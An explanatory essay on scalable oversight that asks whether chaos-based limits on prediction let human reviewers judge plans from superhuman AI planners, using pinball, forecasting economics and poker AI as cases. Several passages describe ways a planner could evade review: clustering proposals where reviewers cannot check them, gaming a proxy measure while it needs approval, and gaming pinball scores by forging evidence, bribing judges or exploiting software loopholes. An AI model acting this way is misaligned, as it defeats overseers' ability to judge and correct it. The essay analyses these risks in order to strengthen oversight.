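# Whether shared limits on prediction narrow the gap between superhuman planners and human reviewers

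## The argument and the counterargument

People often oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system by having it propose plans, which a person or committee accepts, rejects or sends back for changes. This works as long as the reviewers can tell a good plan from a bad one. If the system plans much better than they do, they may approve a plan with a flaw they could not find, or reject a good one because it looks odd. Researchers in AI safety use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

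The planner is the AI system, possibly superhuman, that proposes a plan. The reviewer is the person or group, with or without AI help, who must approve, reject or correct it. The review gap is how much better the planner is than the reviewer at telling good plans from bad ones. The gap is very large in chess, where a modern engine may give up its queen for an advantage many moves later, and even an expert may mistake the move for a blunder.

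Chess has exact rules and no hidden information, so more computing power lets an engine calculate further ahead. Much of the rest of the world does not allow this. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in the known starting state grow until they swamp the forecast. Chaos is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. A forecast or plan can also change the behaviour it is about because people respond to it, an effect called reflexivity. For example, depositors who read that their bank will fail may rush to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Either chaos or reflexivity can leave a system with a prediction horizon, a lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average.

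### The argument in four steps

A chess engine is hard to second-guess because it looks further ahead than people can. A superhuman planner loses that advantage if no one can predict far ahead. The argument that this narrows the gap between the planner and its human reviewers has four steps.

1. Some systems have a prediction horizon for any intelligence, however capable.
2. The limit binds the planner and the reviewer alike. Beyond it the planner has no foresight that the reviewer lacks.
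3. A plan that has to work beyond the horizon cannot lean on a detailed forecast. Unless it succeeds by luck, it succeeds because it responds to events as they happen or because it does well in many different futures.
4. People can judge plans of that sort more easily than they can judge a long chain of exactly forecast moves.

The argument contrasts fixed plans with feedback plans. A fixed plan is a sequence of actions settled in advance, and it works only if the forecast behind it is right. A feedback plan is a rule for responding to what someone observes along the way. A plan's robustness is how well it does across all the futures or models that nobody can rule out. A farmer who sows on Monday because rain is forecast for Wednesday has a fixed plan. If she waters the field whenever the soil is dry, she has a feedback plan. Sowing several varieties, some of which tolerate drought, makes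 her plan more robust.

The four steps come from separate works, none of which contains them all. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), part of an investigation of chaos by the research organisation AI Impacts, argues that prediction has limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Its companion, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), moves from prediction to feedback in a remark about the weather. People can influence the weather a little, by seeding clouds for example, but controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty. The work closest to the whole argument is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They reason from limits on prediction to a small advantage for superhuman strategists, and they care a good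 deal about whether people can evaluate what an AI produces, but they do not argue that successful plans beyond the horizon must work by feedback or robustness.

Two disputes about the third step show that it can count against the reassuring conclusion. One reply to Heninger and Johnson is that a limit on how well an AI can forecast does not limit how well it can plan. Someone with a trustworthy oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, would ask it for a plan that solves their problem, and a good oracle would offer one that does not depend on predicting the unpredictable. This reply accepts the third step but implies that a planner could remain far better than people at finding such plans.

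The other dispute concerns trial and error. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late-2023 essay in the AI newsletter Understanding AI, argues that no one can work out real projects in advance as an engine works out chess moves. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. Its writer put the point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had warned that advanced AI might take over the world. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer would search a large space of designs and choose one "more robust to uncertainty", rather like Lego bricks that click into place without anyone measuring them. So Bostrom accepts that robustness can replace foresight, but he expects it to make a superhuman planner less dependent on experiments. Experiments are one of the ways people can see how a plan is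 going.

### The horizon formula

Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence generously, as a mind with arbitrarily large cognitive ability, memory and computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. They contrast it with the intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows every force and position at one instant and can therefore calculate the whole future. They object that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system does not give even an approximate forecast for long. Knowledge is always approximate because instruments have finite precision, calculations are rounded, outside influences disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise at small enough scales.

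The arithmetic is short. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the starting state is wrong by a small amount d, and errors in the system grow exponentially at a rate r. After a time t the error is

d × exp(rt).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches D, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d × exp(rT) equal to D, dividing by d and taking the natural logarithm gives the horizon:

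T = (1/r) ln(D/d).

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the same formula with one extra constant and treats the formula as well understood. If errors in a system double every day (r is about 0.69 per day), a forecaster who can tolerate an error a thousand times the starting one has a horizon of about ten days. Halving the starting error adds one day.

Now let the planner and the reviewer forecast the same system with the same equations and the same tolerance, but let the planner measure the starting state better. Subtracting one horizon from the other, the tolerance D cancels and leaves the planner's gain:

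T_planner − T_reviewer = (1/r) ln(d_reviewer/d_planner).

If errors double daily, a planner whose starting error is a thousand times smaller can predict about ten days further ahead, and one whose error is a million times smaller can predict about twenty days further. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns.

The logarithm keeps the planner's gain small only when errors grow quickly compared with the time the plan takes to produce results. If errors double every day, a thousandfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by about ten days, which still doubles a ten-day horizon. If errors double every year, the same reduction adds about ten years. The formula also assumes that both the planner and the reviewer know the system's laws of motion. A reviewer with a poor model makes new errors at every step of the calculation, so a planner with a good model has a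 larger lead than the formula gives.

The intrinsic limit is how far ahead anyone could predict with the best possible model and measurements. The practical limit is how far ahead someone can predict with the models and measurements they have. Heninger and Johnson draw the underlying distinction between uncertainty that better work could reduce and uncertainty that nobody can remove. The planner and the reviewer share the intrinsic limit, but their practical limits can differ a great deal.

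Neither the planner nor the reviewer can always find out where the limit lies. Ganguly argues, with a proof sketch that draws on the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no algorithmic agent can compute its own maximal prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. People can still estimate the horizon for a particular system by comparing old forecasts with what happened, but a reviewer cannot count on the planner to prove how far ahead its forecasts hold.

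Chaos also leaves some things predictable. An insurer can set a premium without knowing whose house will burn down next year, because the rate of fires is steady. Similarly, Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of a simple chaotic system's motion can be predicted even though its exact course cannot. They allow that a superintelligence might predict those statistics better than people do. In harder cases, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or the system can settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Even there, they think a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, though it could not recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

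Reflexive systems need separate treatment because the formula assumes laws that stay the same whatever anyone predicts. AI Impacts suggests that markets, where people hunt for patterns and act on them, are probably better described as "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to vanish once enough people notice it. This mainly limits forecasts that many people share. A planner that is the only one to have found a pattern can keep using it, at least until its trades grow large enough for others to notice.

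### Barak and Edelman's case

Barak and Edelman argue against the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own could take control from humanity. They grant for the sake of argument that AI systems will far outperform people across many fields, and that some will be able to carry out strategies lasting years. But they deny that such long-term planners would dominate everyone else. People would have AI too, so the contest that matters is between long-term AI systems and people who work with short-term ones. They picture two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

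According to this argument, short-term and long-term work differ partly in how others can judge them. Others can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits, but nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Their main claim is that skill improves predictions less at longer horizons. For short lead times, a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple one by a wide margin. As the lead time grows, everyone's error rises until it levels off at that of some rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to apply. They cite weather forecasting and suggest that macroeconomic forecasting behaves similarly. They call such systems "chaotic" but note that they mean only sensitivity to starting conditions, not the full formal definition. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

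A thought experiment about oversight compares an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains each recommendation by its effect on something a board can understand, such as revenue. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to win market share. People make the decision and look at the results. The chief executive instead follows the best long-term strategy it can find. The steps of that strategy may not each bring a measurable gain, there is no short justification for it, and it pays off only if the company sticks with it. The board would have to follow blindly, like someone shown the queen sacrifice with only an enormous tree of moves and replies to explain it. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so, and doubt even more that such strategies would work in a world as unpredictable as ours. They do not rule out a third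 possibility, an AI with superhuman gut feeling that makes excellent decisions it cannot explain, but they saw no support for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022.

The evidence about people comes from Dal Bó and colleagues, who had the Swedish army's entrance examination scores for men in various elite occupations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Approximate standard deviations above average |
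|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman think the work of the mayors, members of parliament and chief executives requires decisions that cover longer horizons or affect more people. These leaders score lower than the doctors and lawyers, yet the heads of the largest firms earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about three standard deviations above average.

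The data only weakly support a claim about superhuman planners. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, which is the opposite of what one would expect if strategic skill helped less as more people were involved. The classification of jobs is also open to question. One reader of the essay objected that scientific programmes can run for decades while many companies care mostly about the next quarter. AI Impacts offers a simpler explanation of the pattern. If chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma, and these trade off against intelligence, they will score lower than doctors even if intelligence helps them just as much. A comparison among people, all within a few standard deviations of each other, also cannot show what a mind well outside the human range could do.

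AI Impacts accepts part of the theoretical claim and corrects the rest. It argues that what matters is how chaotic or complex a system is over the lead time, not the lead time alone. The best possible performance in a chaotic system can still take considerable skill, because it is hard to find the right rules of thumb and know when to use them, but each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero. It also thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable. Even in pinball, which AI Impacts uses as an example of a chaotic game, a machine could beat a person by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic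 parts of the table.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that its conclusion fails if there is even one long-range strategy that an AI can use and people cannot match. General reasons to expect diminishing returns do not rule out such an exception, and a capable planner would look for one.

### Where the planner can see further

The counterargument is that the planner's practical limit is longer than the reviewer's. At lead times within the reviewer's limit, both can forecast, and the reviewer can check the planner's forecast against their own. At lead times beyond the planner's limit, neither does better than the baseline, and the four-step argument applies in full. Between the two limits, only the planner can beat the baseline, so the reviewer cannot tell a plan that rests on a true forecast from one that rests on a false one until the results come in.

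The width of this middle range depends on the variable. A forecaster who cannot name the rainy days three months from now may still be able to say that the season will be wet. The width also depends on scale. Small disturbances often grow faster than large ones, so r differs between a single cloud and a whole storm system. It also depends on who has the data, the computing power and the best model. Better models will not push back every horizon by the same amount. According to the anonymous essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), a superintelligence would not be omniscient but would be much better than people at noticing which variables matter. If that is right, a planner's lead would be longest for variables that the reviewer had not thought to watch.

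There is also a selection effect. A planner that searches many plans for the best expected result will tend to choose those that use its strongest forecasts. Where those forecasts go beyond the reviewer's practical limit, its proposals will cluster among plans the reviewer cannot check, even without any intention to deceive.

Chaos can even help a planner that acts as well as predicts. Small causes have large effects in a chaotic system, so a planner that measures the system precisely and keeps measuring can steer it with small pushes. This plan still depends on feedback, because the steering fails once the planner loses contact with the system. But a reviewer might see every push without knowing its purpose.

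AI help for the reviewer has the opposite effect. If the planner shares its measurements and its model, the reviewer's starting error falls to the planner's and the gain in the formula drops to zero. The reviewer then has to decide whether to trust the model, which may be easier than judging each plan because the reviewer can score the model on a long record of past forecasts. Whether the review gap closes therefore depends on chaos, on what the planner's owners share, and on how long that record is.

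### Reading, testing and noticing failure

The claim that feedback plans and robust plans are easier to judge combines three abilities, and a plan can allow one without the others. A reviewer may be able to understand what a plan does and why it should work, test it before committing to it, or notice that it is failing early enough to stop. Barak and Edelman's essay has examples of all three. The AI adviser's short explanations make its advice understandable, engineers can test a bridge's stability before anyone builds it, and a board can see when a measurable step in a strategy has fallen short.

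Barak and Edelman appeal to a theme of theoretical computer science that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics, for example, took thousands of years to discover, and undergraduates now learn it. The principle applies well to a mathematical proof, which a checker can follow line by line, but a forecast comes with no such proof. To check that a chaotic system will be in a certain state next month, a reviewer has to make their own forecast or wait.

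A feedback plan avoids that problem only if someone can write it down. A plan with twenty decision points and three possible outcomes at each has about 3.5 billion branches. Similarly, nobody can list at the start of a chess game all the moves a good player would make in reply to every possible opponent. The practical way to shorten such a plan is to replace the branches with a reasoner that looks at each new situation and decides what to do. If that reasoner is the planner itself, the plan amounts to running the planner and doing what it recommends, and a reviewer who approves it has approved the planner's future judgement. Such a plan uses feedback at every step but is no easier to read than a fixed one. A thermostat is also a feedback plan, and anyone can understand it, so a reviewer can tell little about a plan's readability just from its use of feedback.

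Engineers can learn a good deal about a controller that nobody understands by running it through thousands of simulated emergencies. Other plans are easy to understand but hard to test, such as a one-line rule for responding to a once-in-a-century flood, because there will be almost no floods to try it on. Simulations cover only the futures that someone has thought to include, while robustness depends on how a plan performs in every future that nobody can rule out. If the planner has a better idea than the reviewer of which futures are missing, a plan that passes the tests may still be fragile in a way that only the planner could have predicted.

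Noticing failure early requires a measure that is tied to the final result and moves before it does. In the example of selling at a loss, market share may rise every quarter even if profits never follow. In a footnote about bridges, Barak and Edelman acknowledge the related risk that an AI trained on a measure may over-optimise for it, and they expect standard training techniques to deal with this. The risk is greater when the planner can also predict the reviewer. The reviewer decides whether to continue or stop based on the measure, so a planner that forecasts this reaction well can choose plans that keep the measure favourable for as long as it needs approval. This is another case of reflexivity, now within the review itself, and feedback plans are as exposed to it as fixed ones.

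## Pinball: an exact limit and a way around it

In pinball, a player uses two flippers at the bottom of a sloping table to keep a steel ball in play. The player scores points when the ball hits targets or runs up ramps, and loses the ball if it drops between the flippers. The game has chaos without reflexivity, because the ball does not react to forecasts about it. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the game to quantify the prediction horizon.

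### The twelve-bounce limit

Heninger simplifies the table to three round disks near the top, arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball moves at constant speed until it hits a disk and rebounds perfectly. The goal is to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. A real table adds a slope and powered bumpers, so he reasons that if nobody can predict the simple game, nobody can predict the real one.

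Take two paths the ball might be on, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. If θ measures how far off centre the ball strikes (zero for a head-on hit), the difference in angle is d/(R cos θ). A rebound doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk spreading apart at an angle of 2d/(R cos θ). They then travel at least the distance L to the next disk, by which time their separation is at least

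2L/(R cos θ) × d.

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for these disks. After N bounces the error is at least 5^N times its starting size. Off-centre hits multiply the error by more, and at 60 degrees the factor is 10.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, whatever simulation or launcher it used.

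He says quantum mechanics prevents anyone from starting with less than an atom's width of error, because fixing the position more tightly would make the velocity less certain. That overstates the limit. The uncertainty principle constrains heavy objects far less than light ones, and for a steel ball of about 80 grams it would allow errors roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. The practical obstacle is that the ball and disks are made of vibrating atoms. The correction changes little, though, because a ten-million-fold improvement would extend the prediction horizon by only ten bounces, to 22.

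With time measured in bounces, the horizon formula from the previous section gives the following figures for an error tolerance of 2.4 cm.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2.0 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| 0.00006 mm | 8.0 |
| One atom (0.0000001 mm) | 12.0 |

If a reviewer knows the ball's position to 0.1 mm and a planner knows it to the width of an atom, the planner's measurement is a million times more precise and lets it predict about 8.6 more bounces. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence might start to beat people at predictions after 8 bounces, if it could design sharper cameras or more precise machinery. This assumes people can measure very precisely, since predicting 8 bounces requires knowing the ball's starting position to within about 60 millionths of a millimetre.

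Measured in time, the planner gains almost nothing, because a ball moving at one metre per second makes 8.6 trips across a 5 cm gap in less than half a second. But the planner can predict three and a half times as far ahead as the reviewer, which can be decisive for a particular shot. After six bounces the reviewer's calculated error would be about 1.6 metres, which is longer than the table, while the planner's would be under two thousandths of a millimetre. The planner could therefore aim a ball through six bounces and up a ramp, and the reviewer could not say beforehand whether it would get there. The importance of the planner's advantage depends less on its size than on whether the planner can achieve anything useful between the fourth bounce and the twelfth.

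### Keeping the ball out of the chaos

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though the ball's motion can be chaotic. Heninger attributes this to professionals avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He finds this rather boring to watch, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. He still takes pinball as evidence that chaos limits ability, since a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well. AI Impacts contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe, which most people play perfectly, and chess, where machines have shown that people play far from perfectly. It holds that no intelligence can plan a move in pinball if the ball will bounce more than a few times before coming back.

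A long reply to Heninger's essay disputes the inference from a limit on prediction to a limit on skill. It points out that the calculation describes an idealised table with no player, and that Heninger could have written the same final paragraph if the answer had been 120 or 1,200 bounces instead of 12. The professionals' strategy shows that skilled players can score without predicting many bounces, and nobody has shown where the ceiling on scores lies, if there is one. On some machines, scores have been limited by the counter overflowing or the player needing to sleep.

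The reply supports this with a thought experiment. An agent can choose between two actions. One leads into an environment that nobody can predict even one step ahead, and the other immediately gives the highest possible reward. The agent does best by always taking the second action, so it never needs to learn anything about the unpredictable environment. According to the reply, much of life may be similar. Mastering the flippers and scoring rules of a real pinball machine is hard, but once a player has done so, what the ball might do a hundred steps later hardly matters.

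The reply also treats the speed of control, the quality of prediction and the strength of intervention as substitutes. A player with very fast hands can manage with crude forecasts and light touches, because the ball never has time to stray far. A player with slow hands needs better forecasts or stronger pushes. The reply gives the example of fusion plasma, which control systems keep in check because they are very fast, although they are not very smart. Another participant objected that pinball players avoid the unstable motion rather than control it. The reply's author answered that control usually means avoiding such situations.

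The reply is right about pinball as people play it. Heninger proved a limit on play that keeps the ball among the disks. Catching the ball on a flipper works because it puts the ball in a known place, however uncertain its path had been, so the fivefold growth in error has to start again. A direct shot to the ramp then gives the error hardly any chance to grow.

Suppose a player fails once in every hundred cycles of catching and shooting, and each failure loses the ball. A ball then lasts about a hundred cycles on average, or about a thousand if the player fails once in a thousand. Cutting the failure rate tenfold makes the game ten times as long, whereas cutting the starting error tenfold adds 1.4 bounces among the disks. A machine that never tires and reacts faster than any person could therefore outscore the best human players many times over without predicting any further ahead.

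This strategy requires a calm region where the planner can get its bearings again, a way back to that region, and enough reward close by. Pinball tables are designed to have all three. If a table had no ramps and awarded points only for bounces among the disks, Heninger's limit would hold. A separate reply to arguments from chaos considers how much predictable structure people have yet to discover in the rest of the world. It notes that the argument "chaos is common, so planning fails" would rule out human planning too, and it finds no good reason to assume that little structure remains. A planner that knew of more calm regions than its reviewers would have an advantage that the calculation about bounces does not rule out.

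### What short forecasts are worth

The long reply cites an economic model of how far good control can substitute for long-range forecasts. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018), a working paper that became a journal article in 2021, examines how valuable forecasts at different lead times are to someone who can adjust as they go. Millner and Heyen call it a fallacy to reason, as policymakers often do, that better long-range forecasts must be very valuable because the distant future is very uncertain. They point out that what is distant today will eventually be near enough for a short-range forecast to cover.

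In their model, a decision-maker sets a number X in every period, such as a firm's output or the level of a tax. The best value of X changes from one period to the next, and the loss from missing it is half the square of the distance between X and that value. Changing X also costs α/2 times the square of the change, so moving ten units at once costs ten times as much as moving one unit in each of ten periods. The decision-maker therefore has a reason to look ahead and start moving early. In each period she receives new forecasts for every future period, and the accuracy of each depends only on its lead time.

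The best rule sets X to a weighted average of its current value and the expected best values for this period and all later ones. The weights on the expected values shrink by a constant factor with each step into the future. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and the decision-maker discounts each period by 5%, she puts 58% of the weight on the current X, 19% on the expected best value for this period and about 10% on the one for the next. A forecast for ten periods ahead gets about 0.05%.

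Those weights do not determine which forecasts are worth improving, so Millner and Heyen measured the forecasts' value in two ways. First, they calculated the value of a slight improvement in accuracy at each lead time alone. Long-range forecasts often came out ahead, both because the far future is more uncertain and because an early warning leaves time for gradual, less costly adjustment. Then they gave the decision-maker a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide among all lead times, so that a good short-range forecast could make up for a poor long-range one. She put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into anything beyond ten, even when changing X was very costly.

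If the pinball model applies more widely, a planner that can predict ten steps ahead gains little over one that can predict four, as long as both can keep adjusting. The forecasts a reviewer cannot check are mostly the long ones, so the reviewer could refuse any plan that depends on them and lose little. Short forecasts can also soon be compared with what happened, which lets the reviewer track the planner's accuracy.

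Millner and Heyen's model excludes decisions that people make once and cannot revise. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and live with the choice. The model also assumes that a given miss causes the same loss in good times and bad, so it contains no disasters, whereas in pinball a single miss can lose the ball. To value each lead time separately, Millner and Heyen assume that the best choice in one period reveals nothing about the best choice in another.

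The model's most important restriction for a superhuman planner is that the decision-maker does not affect the world she is forecasting. Millner and Heyen think the model suits a small country adapting to climate change, but not the whole world deciding how much to cut emissions, because those cuts change the uncertainties themselves. A planner that controls a large company or a large share of a market is closer to the second case.

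Slow review also weakens the result, which assumes that the decision-maker can change X in every period. If a committee must approve each change and meets once a year, the planner has to commit for a year at a time. Longer forecasts then regain their value, and the planner's private foresight matters more.

### What the reviewer can check

The exchange over Heninger's essay is about how well a planner could play, and it leaves open whether anyone could judge its plan. An amateur can judge the professionals' strategy. She can understand "catch the ball, aim for the ramp, repeat" without calculating a bounce, test it by watching a hundred attempts, and see it fail when the ball drains. A machine that executed this plan a thousand times better than she could would score far higher, but its plan would be hardly any harder for her to review.

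Suppose the planner proposes the six-bounce shot from earlier because it scores more than the ramp. With atomic precision, the planner can predict the ball well enough to use a stretch of table that looks chaotic to the reviewer. She cannot check this plan by reading it, but she can ask for a hundred launches and count how many go in. Pinball permits this test because another attempt takes little effort and a failed shot does no harm.

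A third kind of plan raises the score without playing better. According to the long reply, someone who truly had to maximise a pinball score would soon look beyond the flippers to the machine itself. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a list on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, collects dozens of ways to convince a judge of a score the player didn't earn, several of which don't involve touching the ball. They include passing off a better player's game as one's own, moving the ball from outside the cabinet, altering the software or the display, forging evidence, deceiving or bribing the judge, and redefining what counts as a record.

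Knowing the bounces perfectly would not expose any of these. Many do not involve the ball's path at all, and in the others the ball goes where the planner said it would. The useful checks concern what the planner may touch and whether the score means what the reviewer thinks it means. She can require the planner to use only the flipper buttons, on a machine she has inspected and kept locked. This rules out magnets and false displays, and barely lowers the planner's score if catching the ball and shooting for the ramp already scores well.

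The restriction does not rule out a fault in the machine's software. A planner might find a sequence of legal shots that makes the machine award points it should not, and an onlooker would see only a ball going up a ramp. The reviewer could still catch this by adding up the points herself from the printed rules and comparing her total with the machine's. She would need rules that give the value of every shot, and she would have to decide whether using a loophole in them counts as cheating or good play, which depends on what she wanted from the game.

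## Poker: robust play that people cannot judge by watching

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up in stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one. Anyone who will not match a bet folds, giving up any claim to the pot, the chips already bet. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. No honest player can foresee the next card, so the planner and the reviewer share an intrinsic limit. Poker also has the reflexivity that pinball lacks, because opponents watch how a player bets and adapt. Decades of computer science research on the game bear on two steps of the argument: whether superhuman play under a shared limit becomes robust, and whether people can easily judge it when it does.

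### Play that no opponent can profit from

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game against an opponent who adapts. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average, because she wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent does. If she instead picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices can always play paper. The opponent then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of the stake per round. If she always picks rock, the same opponent can win the whole stake every round.

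A strategy's exploitability is the most that a perfect opponent could win against it on average, beyond what the rules give that opponent anyway. This opponent knows the strategy in full but not the private cards or the random choices. In symbols,

exploitability(s) = max over t of u(t, s) − v,

where u(t, s) is the opponent's average winnings from playing t against s, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, and the three strategies above have exploitabilities of 0, 0.25 and 1.

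When both players in rock-paper-scissors choose each move at random with equal probability, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average if the players take turns in any favoured seat. In rock-paper-scissors it never wins on average either, but in poker it does, because opponents make mistakes that lose them chips.

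Poker equilibria involve mixing too. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100 more on the last round. Her opponent must pay 100 to call (match her bet) for the chance to win 200, so he breaks even if the bet is a bluff one time in three. If she bluffs less often, he can profit by always folding middling hands, and if she bluffs more often, he can profit by always calling.

Robust play wins less than it could against a predictable opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, mixing the three moves equally only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an older compromise, in which a program computes its strategy as if the opponent followed their observed habits with probability p and played freely otherwise. When p is zero, the program needs no forecast of the opponent.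 As p rises, it wins more if the forecast is right and becomes easier to exploit if the opponent starts playing differently.

### Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus

Programs that approximate equilibrium play overtook professionals between 2015 and 2019. The first landmark was Cepheus, which plays heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned by playing against itself. For every decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it shifted towards the alternatives with the highest totals. It made 1,579 passes through a game with about 14 trillion distinct decision points, which took 200 computers 68.5 days.

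Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Bowling and colleagues computed the exploitability of Cepheus exactly, at 0.986 mbb. They called the game essentially solved because a perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

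No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is far larger. Its two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, which solved a simplified version in advance, treating similar hands and similar bets alike. Late in each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four specialist professionals over 20 days and won by 147 mbb per hand. If the hands are treated as independent, luck alone would produce such a result about 2 times in 10,000.

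Pluribus extended this to six players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. The one-sided p-value is 0.028, and a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15.

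The programs and their opponents faced the same limit on foresight. The programs won by following feedback plans that were nearly robust against any opponent, not by guessing cards, and Pluribus did not adjust to the people it faced. This supports the third step of the argument and Bostrom's expectation that a smarter designer would choose designs more robust to uncertainty.

### The cost of a winning record

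A reviewer who cannot follow the play can still count chips, but luck makes this slow. If winnings vary with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the average over n hands has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 10/√n. For a margin of 0.05 big blinds,

n = (1.96 × 10/0.05)² ≈ 154,000 hands.

That margin equals 50 mbb, which Bowling and colleagues cite as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Someone playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need about 64 days. A margin half that size would take four times as long.

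Claudico, an earlier no-limit program, lost to four professionals by more than 90 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands in 2015. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) places the result only on the edge of statistical significance. The standard deviation in the paper's simulated no-limit games was about 13 big blinds, which gives a margin of error of about 90 mbb after 80,000 hands.

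AIVAT, the method they introduced, removes much of the luck by correcting each hand's result in three ways:

- It corrects for the cards. Suppose a program's position is worth 5 big blinds on average over all the cards that might come next, and the card that comes raises it to 12. AIVAT subtracts the lucky 7.
- It corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way, because it knows the probabilities behind them.
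- It replaces the result for the program's actual cards with an average over all the private cards it might have held, weighted by how likely it was to have played each of them that way.

The corrections average out to zero even if the estimates of a position's worth are poor, so a player cannot look better by exploiting them. Poor estimates only remove less of the luck. In a million simulated hands, Burch and colleagues used rough estimates from a tiny version of the game and still cut the standard deviation by more than two-thirds. The same precision then takes about a tenth as many hands, roughly 15,000 instead of 154,000.

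The Pluribus experiment depended on AIVAT. Without it, 10,000 hands with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds would have had a standard error of 100 mbb, twice the program's winning margin. Needing fewer hands matters because testing against people is expensive. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the example of the Libratus match, in which four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days for a share of $200,000. But AIVAT requires the probabilities with which at least one player acts, so a reviewer can use it only on a program that discloses its strategy and not just its moves.

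### Strong records, weak strategies

Even a precise winning record only shows how a program did against the opponents it faced. To measure this, Bowling and colleagues had earlier limit programs play two million hands each against Cepheus and compared each program's losses with its computed exploitability.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to a perfect opponent (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
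| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 23 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

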